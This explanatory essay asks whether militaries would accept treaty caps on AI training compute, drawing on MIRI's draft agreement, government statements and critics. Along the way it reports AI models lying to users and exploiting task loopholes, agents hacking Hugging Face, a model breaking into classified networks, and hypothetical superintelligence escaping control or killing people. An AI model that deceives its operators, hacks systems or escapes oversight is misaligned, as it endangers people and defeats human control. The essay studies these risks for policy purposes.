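# Would Major Military Powers Accept AI Training Limits That Bind Their Own Defense Programs?

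## What would it mean to limit a military's AI training?

A training limit is a rule that forbids or sets conditions on training AI models above a stated size. Researchers and campaigners who fear that humans could lose control of very capable AI have proposed putting such a limit in an international agreement. Some of their drafts apply the limit to everyone, so an air force or an intelligence agency would face the same limit as a company.

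One of these drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives exact figures, so readers can work out what it would allow a defense ministry to do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The institute's staff think that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. The United States and China would run the agreement together, and other states would join later. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to adopt it is missing, and they describe their figures as guesses.

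### Training a model and running one

A large AI model is at bottom a list of numbers, called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them. During training a computer adjusts these numbers again and again until the model's output matches its examples more closely or earns a higher score. In the first stage, pre-training, the model picks up general patterns from an enormous body of text and other data. Post-training follows, much of it by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as useful assistants. (Jared Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.)

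Running a finished model, called inference, does not change its parameters. An analyst who asks a model to summarize a week of intercepted messages is running it, while an agency that trains it further on ten years of intercepts to change how it interprets them is post-training it. A training limit applies to post-training and leaves inference mostly unrestricted.

### Why the limit counts arithmetic

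Scher and colleagues propose capping training compute as a proxy for what a model can do. They would rather cap abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it, and they want to stop before a dangerous model exists. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For language models, a common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters that learns from 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.

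Compute can serve as a proxy for a model's ability because of scaling laws. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that a model's loss, roughly the size of its errors when it predicts text, falls along a power law as parameters, data and compute grow. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts loss by about the same proportion. But loss doesn't directly measure the abilities people worry about, and the power law doesn't show when a model will be able to find security flaws in a navy's networks. Limiting compute is still practical for a treaty, because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which a rival has some chance of finding.

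A limit could instead be set on loss itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Kaplan points out that loss reflects only pre-training, so a limit on loss alone would miss whatever reinforcement learning adds. Rival militaries would also find a loss limit harder to verify, because an outsider can estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they run, but would have to rely on the model's owner to disclose its loss.

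A limit on training compute would weaken every year, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required falls to a third each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve in two years what takes 9×10²⁴ today, and in a little over four years it would match a present-day run of 10²⁶. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself.

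How quickly a low cap would erode is less certain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han paired typical model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with typical datasets from those years, and trained the combinations at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data had cut the compute needed 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. But these were tiny runs, and many algorithmic improvements do little at small scale and help more as compute grows, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A world that held everyone to 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore miss some of the gains that the largest developers enjoy, and its cap might weaken more slowly than the threefold figure implies. Because the cap would still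 weaken, Scher and colleagues add a ban on research into more efficient training and let the agreement's technical body lower the thresholds. In an emergency, the body's director could lower them immediately for thirty days, after which both the United States and China would have to agree.

### The thresholds and the chip rule

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it beforehand, give the technical body's staff access to the code and data, and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom can refuse. Runs below 10²² FLOP don't need permission. Post-training has a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, and the draft counts any further work on a model that existed before the agreement as post-training.

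A second rule requires any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is a data-center chip from the American firm Nvidia, and 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab owns. This rule supports the first because large training runs take a long time on a cluster small enough to go undeclared. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, on optimistic assumptions about how hard the chips can work. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 100 weeks. The table gives times for other sizes of run and for a cluster a hundred times as large.

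| Training run | Place in the draft | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,600 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Permission needed above this | 7.3 days | under 2 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ceiling for post-training | about 10 weeks | about 18 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ceiling for all training | 2 years | 7.3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100 times the ceiling | 200 years | 2 years |

A military with 1,600 chips could exceed the ceiling in about a week, so the agreement would depend on someone monitoring those chips.

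The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10²⁴. Anyone can download both models, but training either one from scratch would break the cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They deliberately set the cap below the state of the art as a buffer against better algorithms.

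Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including post-training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The largest Claude models may exceed that figure, as contributors noted in a forum thread by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. Some of the strongest models in the world are therefore less than a hundredfold above the proposed ceiling, closer than outsiders had assumed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent gain came from algorithms, that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ would miss some capable models, and that the company now recommends 10²⁵, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He was discussing domestic regulation of companies, but the same reasoning applies to a treaty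 that covers militaries.

### Rules on making and rules on using

A cap on training is a development-based rule, which applies to the making of a model regardless of who makes it or why. Article IV of the agreement by Scher and colleagues bars each state from conducting or permitting training runs above the ceiling, and does not distinguish civilian runs from military ones. Article II presumes that any unauthorized run over the limits aims at superintelligence. A navy that exceeded the cap to plan its fuel deliveries would therefore commit the same breach as a laboratory openly trying to build superintelligence. The consequences could be severe because, according to MIRI, the agreement accepts that states may, as a last resort, mount targeted cyber or military operations against a facility that is developing superintelligence.

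A use-based rule restricts what people may do with a finished AI system. MIRI proposes one as an early step toward the full agreement. The United States and China would jointly commit not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both could keep that commitment and still train models of any size, including models capable of such attacks.

A defense exemption is a clause that takes military or national security work outside a law or agreement. Existing laws, including the European Union's AI Act, already contain such exemptions. Their effect depends on whether the rule limits how AI is used or how it is trained. If a law bans AI that identifies faces in a crowd but exempts the armed forces, the army may scan crowds, but shops and police departments still may not, and the law keeps most of its value. If a treaty caps AI training but exempts the armed forces, an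 exempt training run still produces the general-purpose model that the cap was meant to prevent, with the same abilities and faults. A government can therefore continue training by moving the work into a defense program, and its rivals, knowing this, cannot rely on the cap. Much of the safety advocates' case for binding militaries starts from this difference.

### What a cap would reach in a defense ministry

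A military would mainly lose the ability to build new general-purpose models. A defense ministry might want to train a model from scratch, on public and secret data and at roughly today's frontier scale, for planning, intelligence analysis and cyber operations. The draft would bar both the ministry and its contractors from building it. Defense laboratories would also have to stop researching more efficient training methods and better AI chips, because the research ban applies to states as well as firms.

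Whether the limits would affect the retraining of an existing model depends on the size of the job. By the rule of thumb above, a model with 70 billion parameters reaches 10²² FLOP after about 24 billion tokens of further training and 10²³ after about 240 billion. An army could thus adapt such a model to its manuals, reports and jargon without telling anyone. A bigger job, or the same job on a much bigger model, would require inspection. The Pentagon would then need a Chinese official's approval to retrain a model on American secrets, and the Chinese army would need an American official's. Scher and colleagues mention classified data among the material that inspectors must not copy or disclose, but it still seems unlikely that either side would submit its most sensitive runs on those terms. For secret work, the practical ceiling is therefore probably 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the headline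 figure.

The limits would mostly not cover small, specialized models. Software that detects submarines in sonar data or vehicles in radar images can be much smaller than a frontier language model, and training that takes less than 10²² FLOP needs no approval. The draft also allows research on specific applications if it does not advance general cognitive ability. Its examples are civilian, such as drug discovery, climate modeling and robots for particular tasks, and the article on research neither includes nor excludes weapons. A large specialized model, such as one that flies a combat aircraft, would be harder to accommodate. The technical body may authorize larger training runs for activities it considers safe, and self-driving vehicles are on its list of candidates, but the United States and China could each veto any authorization.

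Armed forces could also keep using the models they already have. Connecting a finished model to maps, databases or drones does not change its parameters, so it does not involve training, even if the resulting system is built for war. A state that entered the agreement with better models than its rival would therefore keep that advantage, and the cap would do little to restrict military AI that already existed when it took effect. A government that wanted to stop a particular use of those systems would need a rule that restricts use.

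The chip rule would affect more military computing than the ceiling would. The draft's definition of a covered cluster includes every supercomputer, even those that forecast weather or simulate weapons and have never trained a language model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring of such sites at all. They propose varying the inspection method, with more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive facilities. This would relax the inspections but not the limit itself. A military data center above the 16-chip threshold would still have to show, by some means its rival accepted, that it was not training a forbidden model.

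## Why do safety advocates want the limits to bind militaries?

Safety advocates give two reasons for making a training limit cover armed forces. They think a very capable AI model could escape control no matter who built it, so a military model would be as dangerous as a commercial one. They also expect that governments would use a defense exemption to continue the banned training, and that rivals would then stop complying. A state could accept the second reason without accepting the first.

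### The argument from loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. The argument for binding militaries on this ground has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A sufficiently capable AI system may escape its operators' control, with catastrophic results.
2. Nobody yet knows how to prevent this reliably.
3. The danger begins while developers are training and testing the system, before anyone puts it to use.
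4. None of this depends on who owns the system.
5. An exempt military program would therefore carry the same risk as the civilian programs that the limit stops.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, called for a worldwide ceiling on training compute in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a March 2023 essay in *Time*, with "No exceptions for anyone, including governments and militaries." Later that year, Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, put the idea into treaty language in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). His draft prohibits the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI systems above the cap. A military would have to give up any existing model that exceeded the cap, whereas the agreement by Scher and colleagues lets armed forces keep running the models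 they have.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and its website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Like the agreement by Scher and colleagues, this draft binds governments as well as companies, but any exception would need the votes of two-thirds of a 15-member council. A defense ministry would need ten votes for an exception, of which its own government could cast at most one.

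Some people with defense backgrounds share safety advocates' worry about superintelligent AI. Des Browne, a former British defense secretary, calls a nuclear weapon "an instrument rather than an agent" in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), an essay for the London defense think tank RUSI. A nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off, and he expects that superintelligent AI could do all three. Browne does not discuss exemptions for armed forces, but he writes that no state has an interest in "any actor" developing such a technology, which seems to include them. Miotti is more explicit in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), writing that no country has an interest in anyone building it, "including itself." He notes that Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff,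 backed a public call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence. Browne signed a call for prohibition the same year. Browne and Mullen had left their defense posts long before, so their support is weak evidence of what a serving minister or general would accept.

### Is loss of control too speculative to plan on?

Scher and colleagues base the first two premises on how developers make AI. Training sets a model's parameters automatically, and nobody can read them well enough to predict how the model will behave in situations unlike its training. Developers therefore cannot write a goal into a model or check which goals it has acquired. Scher and colleagues point out that current models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to stop them. They infer that developers are unlikely to solve the harder problem of controlling a superintelligence before someone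 builds one. Such a system might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that ignores human survival.

This evidence is stronger for the second premise than for the first. Today's models sometimes lie and cheat, which shows that developers' control is imperfect, but these models are far from able to overpower a government. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcome is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, who considered what would happen if AI came to outperform humans at every task. About 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad result such as human extinction, so most put the chance lower.

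A defense ministry could reply that it cannot give up a military advantage because of a danger nobody has observed. Scher and colleagues argue that governments already impose strict safety rules on nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than an AI catastrophe and would kill far fewer people. The comparison is imperfect, because engineers can estimate a reactor's risk from the failure rates of its parts, while estimates of AI risk are mostly opinion. Browne argues for caution because nobody has done a calculation for superintelligence like the one that preceded the first nuclear test in 1945. Some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead only after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely.

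Browne's point is a good reason not to treat the risk as zero, but a military deciding whether to stop would care how large the risk is. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless state might go ahead if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They think the true odds are far worse, and that leaders who understood this would stop. Their hopes for a treaty therefore depend on persuading leaders that catastrophe is likely, which is much harder than persuading them that it is possible.

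### Does the danger begin before anyone uses the model?

A model has little opportunity to do harm during pre-training, but developers often let it act during reinforcement learning, for example by writing and running code. They also give it tools during internal tests. A model can therefore do harm before release, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found when they investigated for the evaluator METR how OpenAI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

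Scher and colleagues have two objections to rules that cover testing but not training. Under such rules, a ministry could train a model, test it on an isolated network and delete it if it proved dangerous. First, a new model's abilities are hard to predict, so developers might not know that a test needed extra precautions. Second, once a dangerous model exists, a treaty would have to control who runs it as well as who trains it, which would require more intrusive monitoring. A thief could also copy the model before it was deleted.

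Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares continued development to driving toward a cliff in fog, knowing that the edge is getting closer but not where it is. This uncertainty is also a weakness in the argument, which gives no reason to think the danger begins at any particular amount of compute. Many models above the proposed ceiling are already in wide use, and none has caused a catastrophe. A ministry could accept all four premises and still say that the ceiling is much too low. But that would be a reason to raise the ceiling for everyone, not to exempt the military.

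### Would a military be a safer owner?

A defense laboratory would train models with the same methods a company uses and would understand the results no better. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, considers a future in which the US government runs its own project and races to control AI development worldwide. The project would still have to avoid building misaligned systems, whose goals conflict with those of their operators. One of MIRI's open questions is what safety plan would let the people in charge notice in time that their strategy had become too dangerous.

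The ministry's best reply is that armed forces would be more careful than companies. They already guard nuclear weapons. They can cut a laboratory off from the internet, vet its staff and imprison anyone who leaks, and they have no customers waiting for the next product. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, make a detailed case for similar precautions, but for an international laboratory. It would keep its computers off the internet, use specialized hardware and divide its scientists into separate groups so that few people knew the whole project. As evidence that secrecy can work, they cite the Manhattan Project, which the US military kept secret from 1942 to 1946 even though 130,000 people worked there at its peak.

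Most of these precautions are designed to stop people from stealing a model. They would do less to stop a capable model from deceiving the staff who work with it, and secrecy would keep out independent experts who might notice a problem. Isolating the computers would help more, but a model that attacks networks or plans operations needs connections to other systems. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that an internet connection makes AI more capable, and that competition therefore favors unsafe systems. They hope to escape this pressure by having only one laboratory in the world, but a national military racing against a rival would feel it strongly.

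Military networks may also be less secure than the ministry's reply assumes. According to Miotti, General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of their classified systems within hours. Breaking out of an isolated network is a different task, but it requires many of the same skills, so it would be unwise to assume that a classified network could contain such a model.

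Even so, care could lower the risk, so the fourth premise is too strong. The advocates need only the weaker claim that no owner can make the risk acceptably small. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's program had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and that military discipline would cut this to 5%. Rival powers would probably all insist on the same exemption. If five militaries used it and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The actual chance would probably be lower, because the five would use similar methods and tend to succeed or fail together, but it could still exceed the 10% risk from the company's program.

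### What if misuse is the main danger?

Some people worry less about AI escaping control than about what humans will do with it, such as terrorists using it to design a biological weapon. If misuse is the main danger, it matters a great deal who owns the model. Most governments would trust their own armed forces with a model they would never let a terrorist have. A domestic law that restricted companies but exempted the military could then make sense.

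The same reasoning works badly in a treaty between rivals, because the misuse each fears most may well be an attack by the other's military. A Chinese planner worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks would gain little from a treaty that restrained American companies but left US Cyber Command free. Fear of misuse would lead each government to want an exemption for its own military but not for its rival's, and neither could expect to get those terms.

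The United States and China could agree to keep the strongest models away from everyone else while continuing their own military programs. That would reduce the risk from terrorists, but not the risk that either military loses control of its own model. The preamble to Miotti's draft treaty lists both misuse and uncontrolled AI as dangers, and Scher and colleagues expect that a halt to development would reduce both. They add that governments that dismiss the fear of losing control could still support a halt for other reasons.

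### Where would the banned work go?

In his 2023 essay Yudkowsky also asked for international agreements to stop the banned work from "moving elsewhere." He meant to other countries, but a defense exemption would let the work move to the military in the same country. Training a frontier model takes chips, data and a fairly small group of specialists. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research their agreement would restrict. If a treaty stopped commercial laboratories but exempted defense, a ministry could hire those people, rent the idle chips and pay a company to train the model the company had already planned. An exemption would also give governments a legal way to build large secret AI facilities. Scher and colleagues think such state-run facilities probably do not exist yet, but that governments may build them as they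 recognize AI's strategic importance.

Limits that exempted militaries would probably still stop some training. Investors fund commercial training because they expect to sell the result to a huge number of customers, whereas a defense ministry would have to fund it from its own budget, so an exempt program might be smaller than the industry it replaced. But a rival could not count on this. It would see the other side's best researchers move into a sector that inspectors could not enter, and it would have to plan for the possibility that training there was continuing at full speed.

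An exemption would also make the rest of the treaty harder to check. If the treaty bans every large training run, any that an inspector finds is a violation, but if military runs are exempt, the owner can claim that the run was military. A government could likewise claim that missing chips had gone to the exempt program.

This second argument does not depend on believing that AI will escape control. Even a government that worried only about a rival getting ahead would have no reason to stop its own training if the rival could continue under a military label. Governments that dismiss the risk of extinction may therefore find this argument more persuasive than the first.

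### Could one international project be exempt?

Some supporters of a cap would allow one exception. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) proposes that only the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), an international laboratory he designed with Hausenloy and Dennis, could train above the cap. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches humans across a wide range of intellectual work.) National militaries would not be exempt. His draft treaty does not include MAGIC, but it calls for an international agency that would research powerful AI and could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

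Hausenloy and colleagues want one laboratory, MAGIC, because they think audits of finished models come too late. A model's abilities may improve rapidly during training, so somebody has to watch each run constantly and be ready to abort it. MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. It would try to match their abilities with designs it could prove safe, and build more capable models only after it succeeded. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough, and with no competitors it would have little reason to hurry.

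Critics of MAGIC's exemption object that the outcome would be the same whoever built the system. The cap exists because nobody, including an international staff, knows how to keep very capable AI under control. The exemption also makes it hard to choose a threshold. If the threshold is so low that exceeding it is clearly safe, states will want to exceed it for important projects of their own. If nobody can be sure that exceeding it is safe, MAGIC should not do so either. It is also easier to ask every state to give something up than to ask most of them to trust whoever runs the one exception.

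The objection is convincing against a laboratory that pushes quickly toward superintelligence, but weaker against one that spends years rebuilding existing abilities in a safer form. A single careful project would surely be less dangerous than five competing ones. But if MAGIC succeeded, whoever controlled it might have enormous power. *Draconian measures can increase the risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly warns that the people in charge of any regime that controls the world's supply of compute could establish permanent authoritarian rule. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it might leave superintelligence in the hands of one to ten people.

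MAGIC would also be hard for a defense ministry to accept. The ministry would have to close its own program and rely on a laboratory it did not command, while worrying that a rival's scientists working there might take home what they learned. Hausenloy and colleagues expect some of this trouble and suggest that MAGIC screen its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

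The disagreement is partly about timing. Scher and colleagues would first ban large training runs for everyone. They would consider a globally monitored project after researchers had a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match what people want. Others want an international body much sooner. The more recent *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* builds on MAGIC and proposes an international organization to control computing resources.

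### Which premise must a defense ministry reject?

A defense ministry that supports a cap on companies' AI training because AI might escape control, but wants an exemption for itself, must believe that its own program would be safe where a company's would not. It must also believe this of its rival's program, because the rival would claim the same exemption. Few defense ministries are likely to have that much confidence in a rival.

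A ministry that opposes a cap for everyone has more choices. It can reject the first premise and say that AI will not escape control, or reject the second and trust researchers to find reliable methods in time. If it rejects the third, it should prefer rules on how people use AI over rules on how they train it.

A defense ministry could also accept all four premises and refuse to sign without contradicting itself. The premises imply that a military program is as dangerous as a civilian one, but they don't settle whether building the system is more dangerous than letting a rival build it first. A ministry might refuse because it expects its rival to cheat or fears defeat more than loss of control.

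Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI development as "a race to suicide" in which nobody gains military dominance. Scher similarly says that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, while a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else. But this argument would persuade only a defense ministry that expects to build a system it cannot control. Another ministry might hope to stop earlier, with a model strong enough to win a war but weak enough to control.

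## Why do defense establishments refuse to cap their own AI capability?

Military officials refuse mainly because they expect a rival to keep building if they stop. They also don't want outsiders deciding what defenses they may have, and they want strong models to protect their own networks. Their supporters add that nobody could count AI the way inspectors count missiles. But officials have mostly addressed other questions, such as whether to slow down or accept a supplier's conditions. As far as the public record shows, nobody has formally asked the American, Chinese or Russian government to accept a cap on AI training that would bind both its armed forces and its rivals'. The conclusion that they would refuse is an inference, with much better evidence for the United States than for China or Russia.

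### What have governments said?

European governments have written defense exemptions into law. Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a contractor runs them. Article 3 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a 2024 human rights treaty, excludes national defense and lets each member exempt work that protects its national security. Csernatoni (2024), in *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, says the EU's exclusion is based on the member states' sovereign right to ensure their security and protect their most advanced defense capabilities.

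The military exemptions in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention are weak evidence about whether states would accept a training cap. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, and the Council of Europe's statute excludes defense from its work, so both bodies would probably have exempted armed forces from rules on any technology. Neither text caps training, though the AI Act puts extra duties on companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The two texts also offered European defense ministries nothing in return for accepting limits, such as a matching limit on Russia's army.

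American officials have been more direct. When an open letter in the spring of 2023 asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, John Sherman, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, answered "No" (Demarest, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*, 2023). In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the idea. President Trump replied that the United States must keep its lead over China and that "negative forces" were worrying about "things that won't happen" (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*). Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, called AI a race that the country must not lose (Népszava, *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje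 az AI-versenyt*, 2026, citing *Politico*).

In response to a call for a coordinated slowdown, the Pentagon's top AI officer said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach" (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). That objection hardly applies to a coordinated slowdown, and even less to a treaty that also bound China. Someone who opposes unilateral disarmament could consistently accept a limit that the rival also kept, though no American official has offered to accept one. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes Trump as treating AI leadership as central to the competition with China, and expects little global cooperation until a major incident occurs.

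In a January memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" and orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). He tells them to spend heavily on computing power, give leading models to three million soldiers and civilian staff, and deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. Meink takes the same position in the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, writing that carrying it out is "not optional."

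Hegseth's memorandum is mostly about obtaining and using models that companies train. A cap that bound only companies would hurt the Pentagon too, unless it began training frontier models itself. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* similarly argues that defense exemptions in general do not fully shield armed forces from civilian rules, because those rules shape the market in which they buy their tools. A defense ministry that wants the best AI thus has a reason to oppose even a cap that exempts it.

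The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy*, released two weeks after Hegseth's memorandum, barely mentions AI. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that its sentence on AI, which is about reviving arms production, is the only one to use the word "technology." The 2022 edition referred to technology more than 70 times. The strategy's goal is also more modest than the memorandum's "Military AI Dominance." Under the strategy, the United States does not seek to dominate China, only to prevent anyone from dominating it or its allies. A verified cap on both sides might serve that goal, but it would be harder to reconcile with the strategy's call for a "favorable balance of military power" in the Indo-Pacific (Bloomberg Government, *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China*, 2026).

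Csernatoni writes that China's 2019 defense white paper promoted a theory of "intelligentized warfare," in which AI is vital to modernizing the People's Liberation Army. That gives the army a motive to refuse a cap, but China's conduct in the UN talks on autonomous weapons is better evidence of how it would respond to a treaty proposal. In 2018 its delegation called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them, so China was willing to consider a rule that left its laboratories free. When American executives proposed a slowdown in 2026, China called it a "Cold War tactic," according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

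For Russia, too, the best evidence comes from the talks on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing rules. Russia has resisted binding rules, and the United States proposed a nonbinding agreement, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) in The Science Diplomat. A government that resists binding rules on weapons that select their own targets would probably also resist a binding cap on AI training. But Russia has far less computing power than the United States or China, so it might gain from a cap that held them both back.

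### Would China cheat?

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) is the fullest case against limits on AI. It is by Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. In their view, the rule of law would make American companies obey a treaty, while Communist Party officials would make sure Chinese companies did not. China would then catch up while the United States stood still. They say China already does this with trade agreements, taking the benefits and using state power to block enforcement.

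They also point out that when one side obeys an arms control treaty and the other doesn't, the cheater learns more about the forbidden weapons. An AI treaty could have the same effect, especially one like the draft by Scher and colleagues, which bans research into more efficient training as well as large training runs. After ten years of compliance, American researchers might understand powerful models less well than Chinese researchers who had continued in secret, and might struggle to recognize or counter what the Chinese had built.

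Dodge and Hochberg's main historical examples are Soviet violations of nuclear agreements and Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which limited its army after the First World War. The German example supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, because by their own account the other parties knew Germany was cheating and lacked the political will to respond. Better inspection would not have helped, since a treaty also needs members who will act on what inspectors find. This is a serious worry for AI because punishing a hidden training run might require attacking a nuclear power.

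Dodge and Hochberg's boldest claim is that meaningful verification is "almost impossible" against an adversary. They support it with evidence that chips and computing time already get past American export controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over a scheme that allegedly hid the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters reviewed more than 50 Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 organizations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of the section containing these arguments from a conversation with one of them, and that they edited the result. Claude's role doesn't make the arguments wrong or the cases of evasion less important.

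How much smuggling matters depends on what a cheater hopes to build. With 1,600 H100s, a cheater could break the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues within about a week. Those chips would cost around $50 million at 2025 prices, which a large military could easily hide in its budget. But matching the scale of the strongest current models within ten weeks would take about 16,000 H100s, which would cost half a billion dollars and use a lot of electricity. Violations large enough to overtake the current frontier would therefore be harder to hide than small ones, at least until better algorithms reduced the number of chips required.

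Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also depends on controlling chips. They want Washington to deny China hardware, cloud access, software and skilled workers, and to extend the controls to chips already "in the wild." American officials would have to find out who holds large numbers of chips, which is much of a treaty inspector's job, and do it without China's consent. If chips are too easy to hide for a treaty to work, they are also easy to smuggle past export controls.

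Export controls have one advantage over a treaty, since they can partly fail and still be useful. If a third of the banned chips reach China, the controls have still slowed it down. A state that has stopped its own training can't tolerate leaks on that scale, because its safety depends on its rival having stopped too. This seems to be the most defensible part of Dodge and Hochberg's case. It shows that a treaty needs much better monitoring than export controls now provide, but not that such monitoring is impossible. Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that Western control of the key inputs will last five to ten years, so export controls would only postpone the problem.

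### Would a government let outsiders restrict its defenses?

A government responsible for defending its people has good reason not to let anyone else veto the means. If a treaty limit turned out to be too low, the country's soldiers and citizens would bear the consequences, rather than the foreign officials who had refused permission for a training run. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, some of the officials with the power to refuse would be Chinese.

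The Pentagon has refused restrictions even from an American supplier. In a January memorandum, Hegseth told officials to use models free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications, and to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In mid-July 2026 the Air Force ordered contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by September 1, but it suspended the order within a month, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads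 off Anthropic by October*).

In August a federal court in California found that one of the Pentagon's two designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on a different law. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

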